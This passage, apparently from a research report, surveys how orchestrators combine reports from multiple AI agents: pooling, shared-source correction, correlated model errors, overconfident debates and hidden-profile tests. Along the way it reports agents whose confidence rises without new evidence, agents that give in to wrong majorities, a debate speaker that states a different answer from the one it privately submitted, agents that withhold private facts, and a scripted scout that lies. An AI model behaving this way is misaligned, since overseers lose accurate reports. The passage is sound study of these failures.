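Linear and logarithmic pooling give different results when agents disagree. If one agent reports 99% and another reports 50% because it knows nothing about the question, the pooled estimate should stay at 99%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 74.5% and logarithmic pooling gives 91%, so both lose information, but linear pooling loses more. However, logarithmic pooling gives any agent a veto. If two agents report 80% and a third reports 0%, the result is 0%, compared with 53% under linear pooling. An orchestrator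 that accepts reports from unknown agents may therefore prefer linear pooling, or reject reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

A compromise is to use logarithmic pooling with weights that add up to more than one. If the weights on three reports of 80% add up to $s$, the combined odds are $4^s$ to 1. With $s = 2$, the combined probability is 94%, which is correct if half of each agent's evidence came from the magazine. But choosing $s$ means guessing how independent the reports are, because the probabilities contain no information about that.

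### Keeping track of sources

When the magazine is worth 2 to 1, an orchestrator that knows the sources can multiply the three reports and divide out the two extra copies of the magazine's evidence, which gives 64 / (2 × 2) = 16. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles derive this correction for any network in which messages travel only forward in time. They use a map of who heard from whom to calculate a weight for every earlier report. In this example, the log odds from each agent's report get a weight of +1, and the log odds from the magazine get a weight of −2.

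They also prove that an agent can make an exact correction from the reports it receives only if every report with a nonzero weight reaches it directly. If the orchestrator hears from the three agents but never sees how strong the magazine's own evidence was, it cannot divide that evidence out, even if it knows that all three read the magazine.

The table compares the methods when three agents report 80%. The last row gives the correct answers.

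| Method | One source | Partly shared evidence | Three independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the odds | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Pool with weights that add up to one | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Divide out shared evidence, using complete records | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |

Agents can also send only what they have just learned. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, robots exchange the new information in each measurement instead of their full current estimates. An agent in the market study would then report "I found customs records for 900 imported bikes" rather than "I am now 85% sure that the market is growing".

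Complete records are hard to keep. Forsling and colleagues note that in a large network of vehicles it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor supplied what. Language agents may drop a source when they summarize, and a data vendor may want to keep its sources secret. A partial record can also mislead, for example if the magazine does not credit the vendor for its figures. Auditing how agents' beliefs change (covered in a later section) could catch some of these cases.

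### Agents that make the same mistakes

Even a perfect record of sources doesn't show whether agents are prone to the same errors. Two agents may read different documents and misread them in the same way because they run on the same model or on models with similar training. Such correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion, just as a shared source does.

A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent voters among $n$ agents whose errors have an average correlation of $r$:

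$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The effective number is how many independent estimates would have an average as precise as that of the $n$ correlated ones. Ten uncorrelated agents are equivalent to ten independent estimates, but with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ they are equivalent to only 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. At that correlation, even a hundred agents are equivalent to fewer than two, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$.

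Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while only 0.02% would be expected if their errors were independent.

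Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models on items where at least 80% of people agreed. In a separate test with definite answers, where the models chose the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step on the original task made their errors more correlated.

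*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in larger multiple-choice tests. The first compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers, so better models may not solve the problem.

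Two models with nothing else in common can still be drawn to the same tempting wrong answer, so they can agree more often than random guessing predicts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounted for each model's own habits in choosing wrong answers. On 46 difficult science questions, an OpenAI model and Anthropic models often gave the same wrong answers with high confidence, but the sample was too small to establish that this happened more often than the baseline predicts. Whatever the cause, two agents that give an orchestrator the same wrong answer will confirm each other's mistake, even if their developers never shared any data.

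Voting among such models can do worse than relying on the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

The effective number uses only correlations between pairs, so it can miss questions that every member of a group gets wrong, even when the average correlation is modest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice versions of such questions, the models almost never all failed at once.

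Using models from different developers is an obvious remedy, but it may achieve little. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can have a small effect. If two models each accept a share $p$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $r$, the share of false claims that both accept is

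$$p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

When each model's error rate $p$ is 10% and the correlation $r$ between their errors is 0.36, 4.2% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering $r$ to 0.26 reduces this share to 3.3%. Halving $p$ to 5% while keeping $r$ at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models by training simple classifiers to detect, from each model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An orchestrator choosing a model to check another model's claims should therefore give accuracy priority over a difference in family.

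### When nobody knows who shares what

A firm that runs all its own agents can find out how exposed it is to shared errors by listing the agents' models and data sources and measuring how correlated their errors are on test questions. This does not remove the risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, among six main ways that systems under a single organisation's control can fail.

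The bike maker cannot do this for outside agents. The vendor's agent and a rival's agent may run on the same model, buy data from the same supplier or delegate to the same third agent, and neither has to disclose it. If the bike maker assumes an error correlation of 0.1 among ten outside agents, it will treat them as equivalent to 5.3 independent voters, but if the real correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.8.

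Even knowing the name of each agent's model may not be enough to tell whether the agents' errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

The bike maker can still run some tests from outside. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking two agents about pairs of opposite claims, of which exactly one must be true. The bike maker could ask whether Poles bought more than 20,000 cargo bikes last year and, in a separate question, whether they bought 20,000 or fewer. If both agents say yes to both questions, they share an error, and the bike maker can tell this without knowing the true figure. In the researchers' tests, after correcting for a tendency to answer yes, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors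 that pairs of models shared in their written answers. However, it would miss the vendor's miscount, because two agents that both rely on the figure of 40,000 will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, just as they would if that figure were correct.

Another test compares stated confidence with results. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises engineers to check whether a tracker's errors match its stated uncertainty and to treat a lasting mismatch as a sign of an overlooked problem, such as a correlation. The bike maker could run the same check on its orchestrator's combined claims, but it would need many claims whose truth eventually becomes known.

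The bike maker can use the formulas to calculate how much confidence the reports justify only if it knows how large the overlap is. If it does not know, the safe choice is to treat all the outside reports as one source and stay at 80%. To justify more confidence, it needs evidence whose origin it can check, such as customs records of cargo bike imports.

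## Debates between language models: confidence that rises without new evidence

Developers often let agents discuss a question before reporting to the orchestrator, hoping that they will catch one another's mistakes. In a multi-agent debate, each agent gives an answer, usually with a stated confidence, then reads what the others wrote and answers again, typically for two or three rounds. Agents should raise or lower their confidence according to the strength of the arguments and objections they read. In several experiments, however, confidence rose on both sides of a dispute, and in groups with the wrong answer as well as groups with the right one.

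### Where the percentage comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one, such as "90%". A developer can also read the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token as it writes. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, the probability of that letter can serve as its confidence. This works less well for prose, where the probability is split among many wordings of the same claim. With repeated sampling, the developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how often it gives the same answer.

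The bike maker can ask the vendor's agent for a percentage or repeat its question, but it cannot see token probabilities unless the vendor reveals them. Repeating the question would not help much here, because an agent that looks up a wrong figure in a database will return the same 40,000 every time.

None of the three methods is reliably calibrated. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reviews earlier research in which token probabilities matched accuracy fairly well until developers trained the models on human preferences, which worsened the match. It also cites a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues that asking models to state their confidence as a percentage worked better than token probabilities on factual questions. Those findings come from models that are now several generations old.

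In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave each question to ten copies of the same small model, which allows a rough test of repeated sampling as a measure of confidence. Before any discussion, an average of 87% of the copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave the most common answer to hard multiple-choice questions. That answer was right at most 75% of the time, because the right answer appeared among the ten only that often. On mathematics problems, agreement was 58% and the most common answer was right at most 40% of the time. Asking the model for its confidence was even less reliable, since it stated 97.6% on average even when it was wrong.

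Larger models are also overconfident when asked. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, examined 23,391 answers that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave to olympiad mathematics problems during group discussions. It stated 79% on average and was right 52% of the time. They also report the expected calibration error, which sorts claims into bands $b$ by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence $c_b$ and the share that were true $a_b$:

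$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|c_b-a_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in the band and $n$ is the total. For the vendor's agent in the bike maker's tally, the formula gives (50 × 2 + 80 × 0 + 100 × 20) / 230, or about 9 percentage points. For gpt-oss-120b, the result was 28 points overall, but only 10 on the easiest of ten tiers of problems and between 31 and 41 on the five hardest.

Anyone with a tally can correct the scale. Isotonic regression replaces each stated confidence with the share of such claims that proved true, and merges neighbouring levels where needed so that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value. In the bike maker's tally, the 90% claims came true less often than the 75% claims, so the method merges the two levels and assigns both 130 / 180, or 72%. On problems not used for the fitting, Jiang and colleagues cut the model's calibration error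 from 28 points to less than one. Before the correction, 75% of the answers had a confidence of at least 70%, and 59% of those were right. Afterwards, only 14% of the answers had a confidence that high, but 91% of them were right.

The correction cannot help if confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from gpt-oss-120b, the right answer had the higher confidence about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. For Google's gemma-4-31B-it, the figure was 54% on biology questions and 44% on mathematics problems, where higher confidence was a slight sign of error.

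### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen set ten models against one another in 60 debates on policy motions, such as whether voters should be able to recall US state governors. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Each model could read all the speeches from earlier rounds. The average bet was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech.

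Only one side can win a debate, so over many debates the chances of winning that two calibrated sides state must average 50%. If two agents meet in 100 debates and each states 80% every time, they would need 160 wins between them to be calibrated, but there are only 100. A single debate in which both sides expect to win is weaker evidence of miscalibration, because two honest agents may have different information that gives each a reason to expect victory. The closing bets in this experiment implied about 100 wins in 60 debates.

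This argument does not depend on who won, so it holds even though the AI judges in the experiment were unreliable, agreeing unanimously on only 38.3% of the debates. Whoever wins, two debaters who both say 80% have an average Brier score of (0.2² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get if both said 50%.

The steady rise in confidence is itself a calibration error. New arguments can raise or lower a calibrated agent's confidence, but the agent should not expect a rise on average. If it had good reason at the start to expect 83% after the closing speech, it should have stated 83% then.

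Prasad and Nguyen repeated the experiment with each model debating a copy of itself, so that neither side could have an advantage in skill.

| Version | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that also made their bets public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
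| Copies whose instructions gave the odds as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Both sides' closing bets were also above 50% in every debate between different models, and in 87.5% of all 240 debates. The paper's text gives the overall figure as 61.7%, but this does not match its table of closing bets and appears to repeat the share of debates between different models in which both sides exceeded 75%.

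Instructing models to consider why their opponent might win helped limit the rise. With this instruction, the average bet in debates between copies of the same model rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

The bets are an imperfect measure of belief. The winner collected both bets, so a debater trying to maximize its winnings should have bet everything or nothing instead of its true probability. This probably explains little of the excess confidence. In the debates between different models, a separate model compared the bets with the debaters' private notes and found a mismatch in only 9.4% of the cases where the notes gave a number. A more important limitation is that the models were predicting whether they would win an argument, not judging whether a claim was true.

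### Confidence on questions with known answers

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates on questions with known answers in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, using open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Stated confidence rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Confidence may have risen more in the debates that ended wrong because it started lower and had more room to rise, but it still finished near 90%. An orchestrator that stops a debate once the agents are sure would therefore accept many wrong answers.

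An agent's confidence in these debates seems to depend more on how confident it was beforehand than on whether it is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. Answers with a stated confidence of 60% to 70% were right 62.9% of the time, while those at 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time.

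Models that judge a debate can also become surer of a mistake. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had models read arguments for a correct and an incorrect statement. In one format, the average confidence of mistaken judges running on Qwen rose from 93.2% to 98.3%. The order of the arguments also mattered. Mistaken judges running on Meta's Llama models improved from 25.2% to 45.8% accuracy when the argument for the correct statement came first, but did not improve when it came second. An orchestrator that lets the most confident agent speak first could therefore influence the result.

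### Giving way to the group

Confidence may also affect who persuades whom. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. Once they agreed, their confidence in the shared answer jumped. However, both models were told to be confident, and the more confident arguments may simply have been better.

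It is less clear whether an agent that starts out more confident keeps its answer longer. Testing this would require changing an agent's initial stated confidence while keeping its evidence the same, which none of these experiments did. Small models may also vary too little in initial confidence for the question to matter. In more than half of Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams running on Qwen or Mistral's Ministral, all ten agents stated the same confidence before the discussion.

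There is better data on how often agents abandon correct answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran three rounds in which ten agents read one another's answers, confidence and reasoning. They tested three small models on two sets of questions. In five of the six combinations of model and question set, agents abandoned a correct answer in 7% to 21% of cases. In the sixth, Ministral on mathematics problems, they did so 70% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 70% to 86% of the time, though this sometimes corrected a mistake.

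Majority pressure does not explain all of this. In a control condition where agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, Qwen still abandoned 6.2% of its correct answers to the mathematics problems, compared with 6.9% in the debates. For Ministral, the extra text in the debates also seems to have disrupted the agents' reasoning. Among 100 mathematics problems that its agents solved by revising alone but got wrong in debate, 56 had started with a majority of correct answers, so in those cases the agents were not giving in to a wrong majority.

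By contrast, agents in a preliminary test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, never abandoned a correct answer in debate. But they adopted the majority answer 95.4% of the time and ended up in almost complete agreement. They were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% when they worked alone. A group can therefore lose accuracy even if no agent gives up a right answer, because agents that start out wrong stop looking for other solutions.

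When only a minority of agents start with the right answer, they usually fail to change the outcome. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, such minorities failed in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. On ethics questions, they failed in 28.8% and succeeded in 1.9%. These agents had stated their answer openly. The next section covers groups that fail because a member never mentions a fact that only it knows.

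*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave agents the answers that real participants had brought to a group discussion, then let the agents discuss the problem. The agent groups reached full consensus far more often than the human groups had. Anyone who treats unanimity among agents like unanimity among people will therefore give it too much weight.

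### When discussion and weighted votes help

Debate often improves on the first answers. In Pitre and colleagues' data, the initial majority was right in about 39% of debates and the final answer in about 56%. The final answer was better in five of the six question sets, all except ethics. Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents answered 25.6% of the mathematics problems correctly when they first tried them alone, and 58.8% after a debate and a vote.

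As with Anthropic's research system, though, much of the gain seems to come from extra attempts and computation. When the Qwen agents revised their answers separately and then voted, they got 61.0% right using less than a third as many tokens as debate. Revising alone scored higher than debate in all six combinations of model and question set, although the difference was not statistically significant for Llama. Jiang and colleagues found that a group solved 89.2% of problems, compared with 78.8% for a single agent, but the group used 12.8 times as many tokens.

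Giving debaters access to new evidence helps more than adding debaters. When Pitre and colleagues gave agents a search tool for questions that require combining several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven brought no significant improvement.

The orchestrator can also weight votes by stated confidence, adding up the confidence behind each answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. If two agents each say with 45% confidence that cargo bike sales are growing and a third says with 95% confidence that they are shrinking, the totals are 0.90 and 0.95, so the dissenter wins. This is sensible only if the third agent's higher confidence reflects better knowledge.

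Weighted voting made little difference with gpt-oss-120b on mathematics. Jiang and colleagues calculated that it would have picked a right answer 50.1% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a plain majority and 49.0% for a random choice among the valid answers. A perfect selector would have reached only 54.9%, because often none of the three identical models gave a right answer. With Gemma on mathematics, following the most confident agent was less accurate than a random choice would have been (36.2% compared with 47.4%).

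Agents do better when developers train them to use confidence well, or train a separate system to combine their answers. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a trained model combined the answers of several language models. When the best single model stated a confidence between 80% and 90%, it was right about 65% of the time, while the combined answers in that range were right about 78% of the time. The combined system was still slightly overconfident, but its overall Brier score was about 10% better. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains the debaters themselves, rewarding them for stating calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and for responding to it correctly. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which stated confidence helped a debate only when it was calibrated and the panel was diverse.

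Agents' confidence from before the debate is also worth keeping, but an orchestrator that keeps only the final messages loses it. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) combines two agents' confidence from before and after they debate, with a discount for double counting, and finds that this works better than relying on the winner's confidence.

Even imperfect confidence can help decide when to stop and ask a person. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examined 4,020 cases in which agents agreed after a debate, 586 of them on a wrong answer. A fixed confidence threshold would have held back 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The error rate among the remaining answers would have fallen from 14.6% to about 4.6%, but roughly a third of all cases would have been referred. That many referrals could be acceptable for a warehouse lease, though perhaps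 not for a routine price check.

### Measuring the calibration of a group

A group needs its own calibration test, because its members' individual results can suggest the opposite of what is true for the group. The table shows the final results for the ten Qwen agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment. Agreement is the average share of agents that gave the most common answer.

| Questions and condition | Average stated confidence | Individual agents right | Agreement | Group's vote right |
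|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, debate | 97.9% | 56.1% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Mathematics, revising alone | 97.7% | 54.0% | 73.0% | 61.0% |
| Multiple choice, debate | 95.1% | 59.9% | 90.1% | 60.7% |
| Multiple choice, revising alone | 93.5% | 62.2% | 81.7% | 66.7% |

On mathematics, the group's vote was right less often after a debate than after the agents revised separately, but agreement was higher. An orchestrator that treats agreement as the probability that the vote is right would be overconfident by about 25 points after debate and 12 points after separate revision. On the multiple-choice questions, this gap also roughly doubled, from 15 points to 29. The individual agents were slightly less overconfident on mathematics after debate than after revising alone, so measuring only individuals could suggest that debate had improved calibration.

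A useful study therefore reports the confidence and accuracy of the individual agents and the group, before and after the discussion. It also needs a comparison group of agents that revise their answers for the same number of rounds without talking, since reconsidering an answer can by itself change both confidence and accuracy. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, the agents' stated confidence was already so close to 100% that debate could hardly raise it, and the harm appeared in the agreement between agents instead.

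Results by difficulty matter just as much. Suppose a group states 80% confidence on every question and is right on 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half. Its overall calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident by 15 points on the hard half. The study should also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A group that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the orchestrator choose which claims to check.

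The answer an agent sends also needs to be checked against the one it was confident about. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, agents first submitted an answer and a confidence privately, and the most confident agent then addressed the group. With gpt-oss-120b on mathematics, the speaker gave a different answer from its private one 20.4% of the time, so the confidence it had submitted was for an answer the others never saw.

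The bike maker can get the figures from before the discussion by hiding each agent's first answer from the others, as the closed register did with subscriptions. But it cannot be sure that outside agents' first answers are independent, since the vendor's agent and a rival's agent may already have shared information.

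## Hidden-profile tests: groups that hold the answer and miss it

The debaters in the last section mostly worked from the same evidence, so talking gave them new arguments but few new facts. A group should gain more from talking when each member knows something the others do not, which is why the bike maker uses the vendor's agent. Social psychologists test this situation with hidden profiles, in which the facts every member knows favour the wrong option and the facts known only to single members favour the right one. The members can find the answer only by sharing what they know.

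### A hiring decision

Suppose four agents assess two candidates, Nowak and Lis, to run the bike maker's Polish business. All four have read the CVs, which show two strengths for Nowak and four for Lis. Each agent has also found one more strength of Nowak's. The first knows that she has opened a Polish branch before, the second that her old team speaks well of her, the third that she did better on a work test, and the fourth that she knows the Warsaw bike dealers. All of these strengths count equally.

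| | Nowak's strengths | Lis's strengths | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent before the discussion | 2 shared + 1 private = 3 | 4 shared | Lis |
| All agents after pooling their facts | 2 shared + 4 private = 6 | 4 shared | Nowak |

If the agents vote straight away, they choose Lis unanimously. If only the first agent reveals its fact, the result does not change, because the other three then count four strengths on each side and the first agent, having learned nothing, still prefers Lis. All four prefer Nowak only after three of them have revealed their facts.

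Exchanging confidence levels instead of facts can make matters worse. If each strength doubles the odds for its candidate, each agent gives Lis odds of 2 to 1. An orchestrator that multiplies the four reports then reaches 16 to 1, or 94%, for the wrong person. The CVs alone favour Lis by 4 to 1, and the orchestrator has counted them four times. If it divides out the three extra copies, as in the correction used for sensor networks, it gets 16/64, which is 4 to 1 for Nowak, the right candidate, even though all four reports favoured Lis.

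The corrected formula fails when facts matter only in combination. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. With two equally likely types, each agent honestly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it sees, so no formula can extract the answer from those two numbers. In a test with such orders, the corrected formula was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the specifications themselves was right in all 60.

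### The experiment with people

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student had read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose the strongest one. When each student had read only two of the strongest candidate's eight good points, 18% did, although the members of each group had read all eight between them.

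The students knew that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others might have different information, but discussion still failed to correct their first impressions. In one version, support for the strongest candidate fell from 25% before discussion to 20% after it, while support for the rival whom the shared facts favoured rose from 61% to 75%.

One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a group of four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of bringing up a fact all four share, but a 30% chance of bringing up an unshared one. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which here is the wrong one. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information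 its members discussed.

### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill as the only option.

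Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Part of this gap is built into the test, because the researchers chose most of the tasks on the basis that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 usually solved them with all the facts and rarely with one member's share. The main finding is that discussion closed little of the gap. Groups using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, but neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

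Human groups struggled too. On three of the tasks, people who chatted for 15 minutes chose correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1 groups. When given all the facts from the start, GPT-4.1 did better than people, choosing correctly 73.3% of the time compared with 60.4%.

### Where the discussion goes wrong

To find the weak point, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in various ways, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

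| Change to the discussion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (15 rounds) | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| A secretary summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Agents learn that they hold different facts | 36.7% |
| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents plays the dissenter | 49.2% |
| Two agents play dissenters | 34.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

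The agents can evidently combine the facts once they have them, but they do not share them, and a secretary cannot summarise facts that no agent has stated. This may be partly because the set-up told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. Another reason is that an agent often cannot tell that its fact matters. For example, an agent that knows a river is just below a bridge may take this as good news if it has not heard about the dam.

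Adding agents did not help either. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the larger groups faced different tasks, with only five tasks per group size.

A newer model shows the same weakness. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Groups voted correctly in 24.6% of discussions, while the model was right 89.7% of the time when given all the facts. The agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, though the text-matching measure used would miss paraphrases. A separate agent was right 25.6% of the time when it read the whole discussion before deciding, compared with 35.9% without the discussion. An agent may also see the problem and keep quiet. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) checks for this by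 comparing agents' private recommendations with their public ones.

Managing who speaks helps far more than a general instruction to share. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur et al., 2026) adds a controller that tracks the agents' beliefs after each message. The controller then asks either the agent that disagrees most with the group to explain its view or the agent that has spoken least to share a fact nobody has mentioned. Across 12 models, average accuracy on HiddenBench rose from 26% with fixed turns to 83%. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the step that calls on quiet agents. The controller compares several possible next messages before choosing one, which takes extra compute. In an open system, an outside agent may also decline to answer.

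Full disclosure is also harder outside the laboratory, where an agent has to read a contract or a company's accounts instead of a handful of facts. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from legal, financial, medical and software documents. Splitting the decisive facts among a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points across eight models. Success fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find those facts in the documents. Additional messages could also do harm. In a test on tax problems, some agents had documents to read but none of the decisive facts. Deleting only those agents' messages raised the share of correct final decisions from 21.2% to 68.9%.

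### A model that mostly passes

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a hidden-profile test with larger differences between models. Groups of four agents on the same model chose by vote between two options in decisions such as hiring, investing or buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, although single agents with all the facts came close to 100%.

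Random guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the weaker groups did worse than chance. This happened because the shared facts favoured the wrong answer and discussion did not correct the error. Mythos 5 overcame this problem without a controller or forced disclosure, which weakens any claim that hidden profiles defeat agent groups in general. It also suggests that the HiddenBench average reflects a generation of models that the best ones have since surpassed.

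Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but the published figures look more like one model doing much better than the rest. They do not show whether general ability or something specific in its training explains its lead. Groups using that model still missed the answer about one time in seven. For a bike maker that cannot see which models its outside agents use, the gap between 85% and 17% is a reason to find out what each agent knows before anyone votes.

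### Four scouts and a liar

A group that misses a private fact gives too little weight to one member. Anthropic tested the opposite mistake, giving one member too much weight, with a listener that relies on four scouts. In each episode, the listener makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot see. The scouts follow a script, and each reports on part of that world. One of them lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. The listener gets no warning, but the scouts' areas overlap, so an honest report will eventually contradict a lie.

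Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" does the same but ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h on the north road and 50 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 40 for the north road and the liar reports 85. The average is 55, so a listener that trusts everyone goes north and loses time. A listener that has learned who lies ignores the 85 and goes south.

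As the scout lied more often, accuracy fell to 0.62 for listeners running on Anthropic's Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally recovered more of the difference between the two rules. The test is easier for the listener because only one of the four scouts lies. If two scouts shared an owner or a faulty source, they could contradict an honest scout and get it excluded.

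### How much to believe a lone voice

Making agents more suspicious would help against the lying scout, but it would also make them more likely to dismiss the one member who knows about the dam. Anthropic therefore argues that only raising or lowering agents' overall level of trust fixes one failure but worsens the other.

A small calculation shows why no setting suits every group. Suppose one agent reports a fact that would overturn the group's choice, and nobody else can confirm or deny it. Before the report, the listener gives such a fact a one in five chance of being true. Every agent would report the fact if it were true, and a share $d$ of agents would also report it if it were false. By Bayes' rule,

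$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{1}{d}=\frac{1}{4d}$$

so the listener should believe the report if $d$ is below 25% and ignore it if $d$ is above. The table gives the number of mistakes in 1,000 such situations, in 200 of which the fact is true.

| Share of agents that would report a false fact | Mistakes if the listener believes every lone report | Mistakes if it ignores them all |
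|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 200 |
| 10% | 80 | 200 |
| 25% | 200 | 200 |
| 40% | 320 | 200 |

A firm's own agents might belong in the top row and a public network of strangers in the bottom row. An agent that is equally suspicious in both settings will do badly in one of them.

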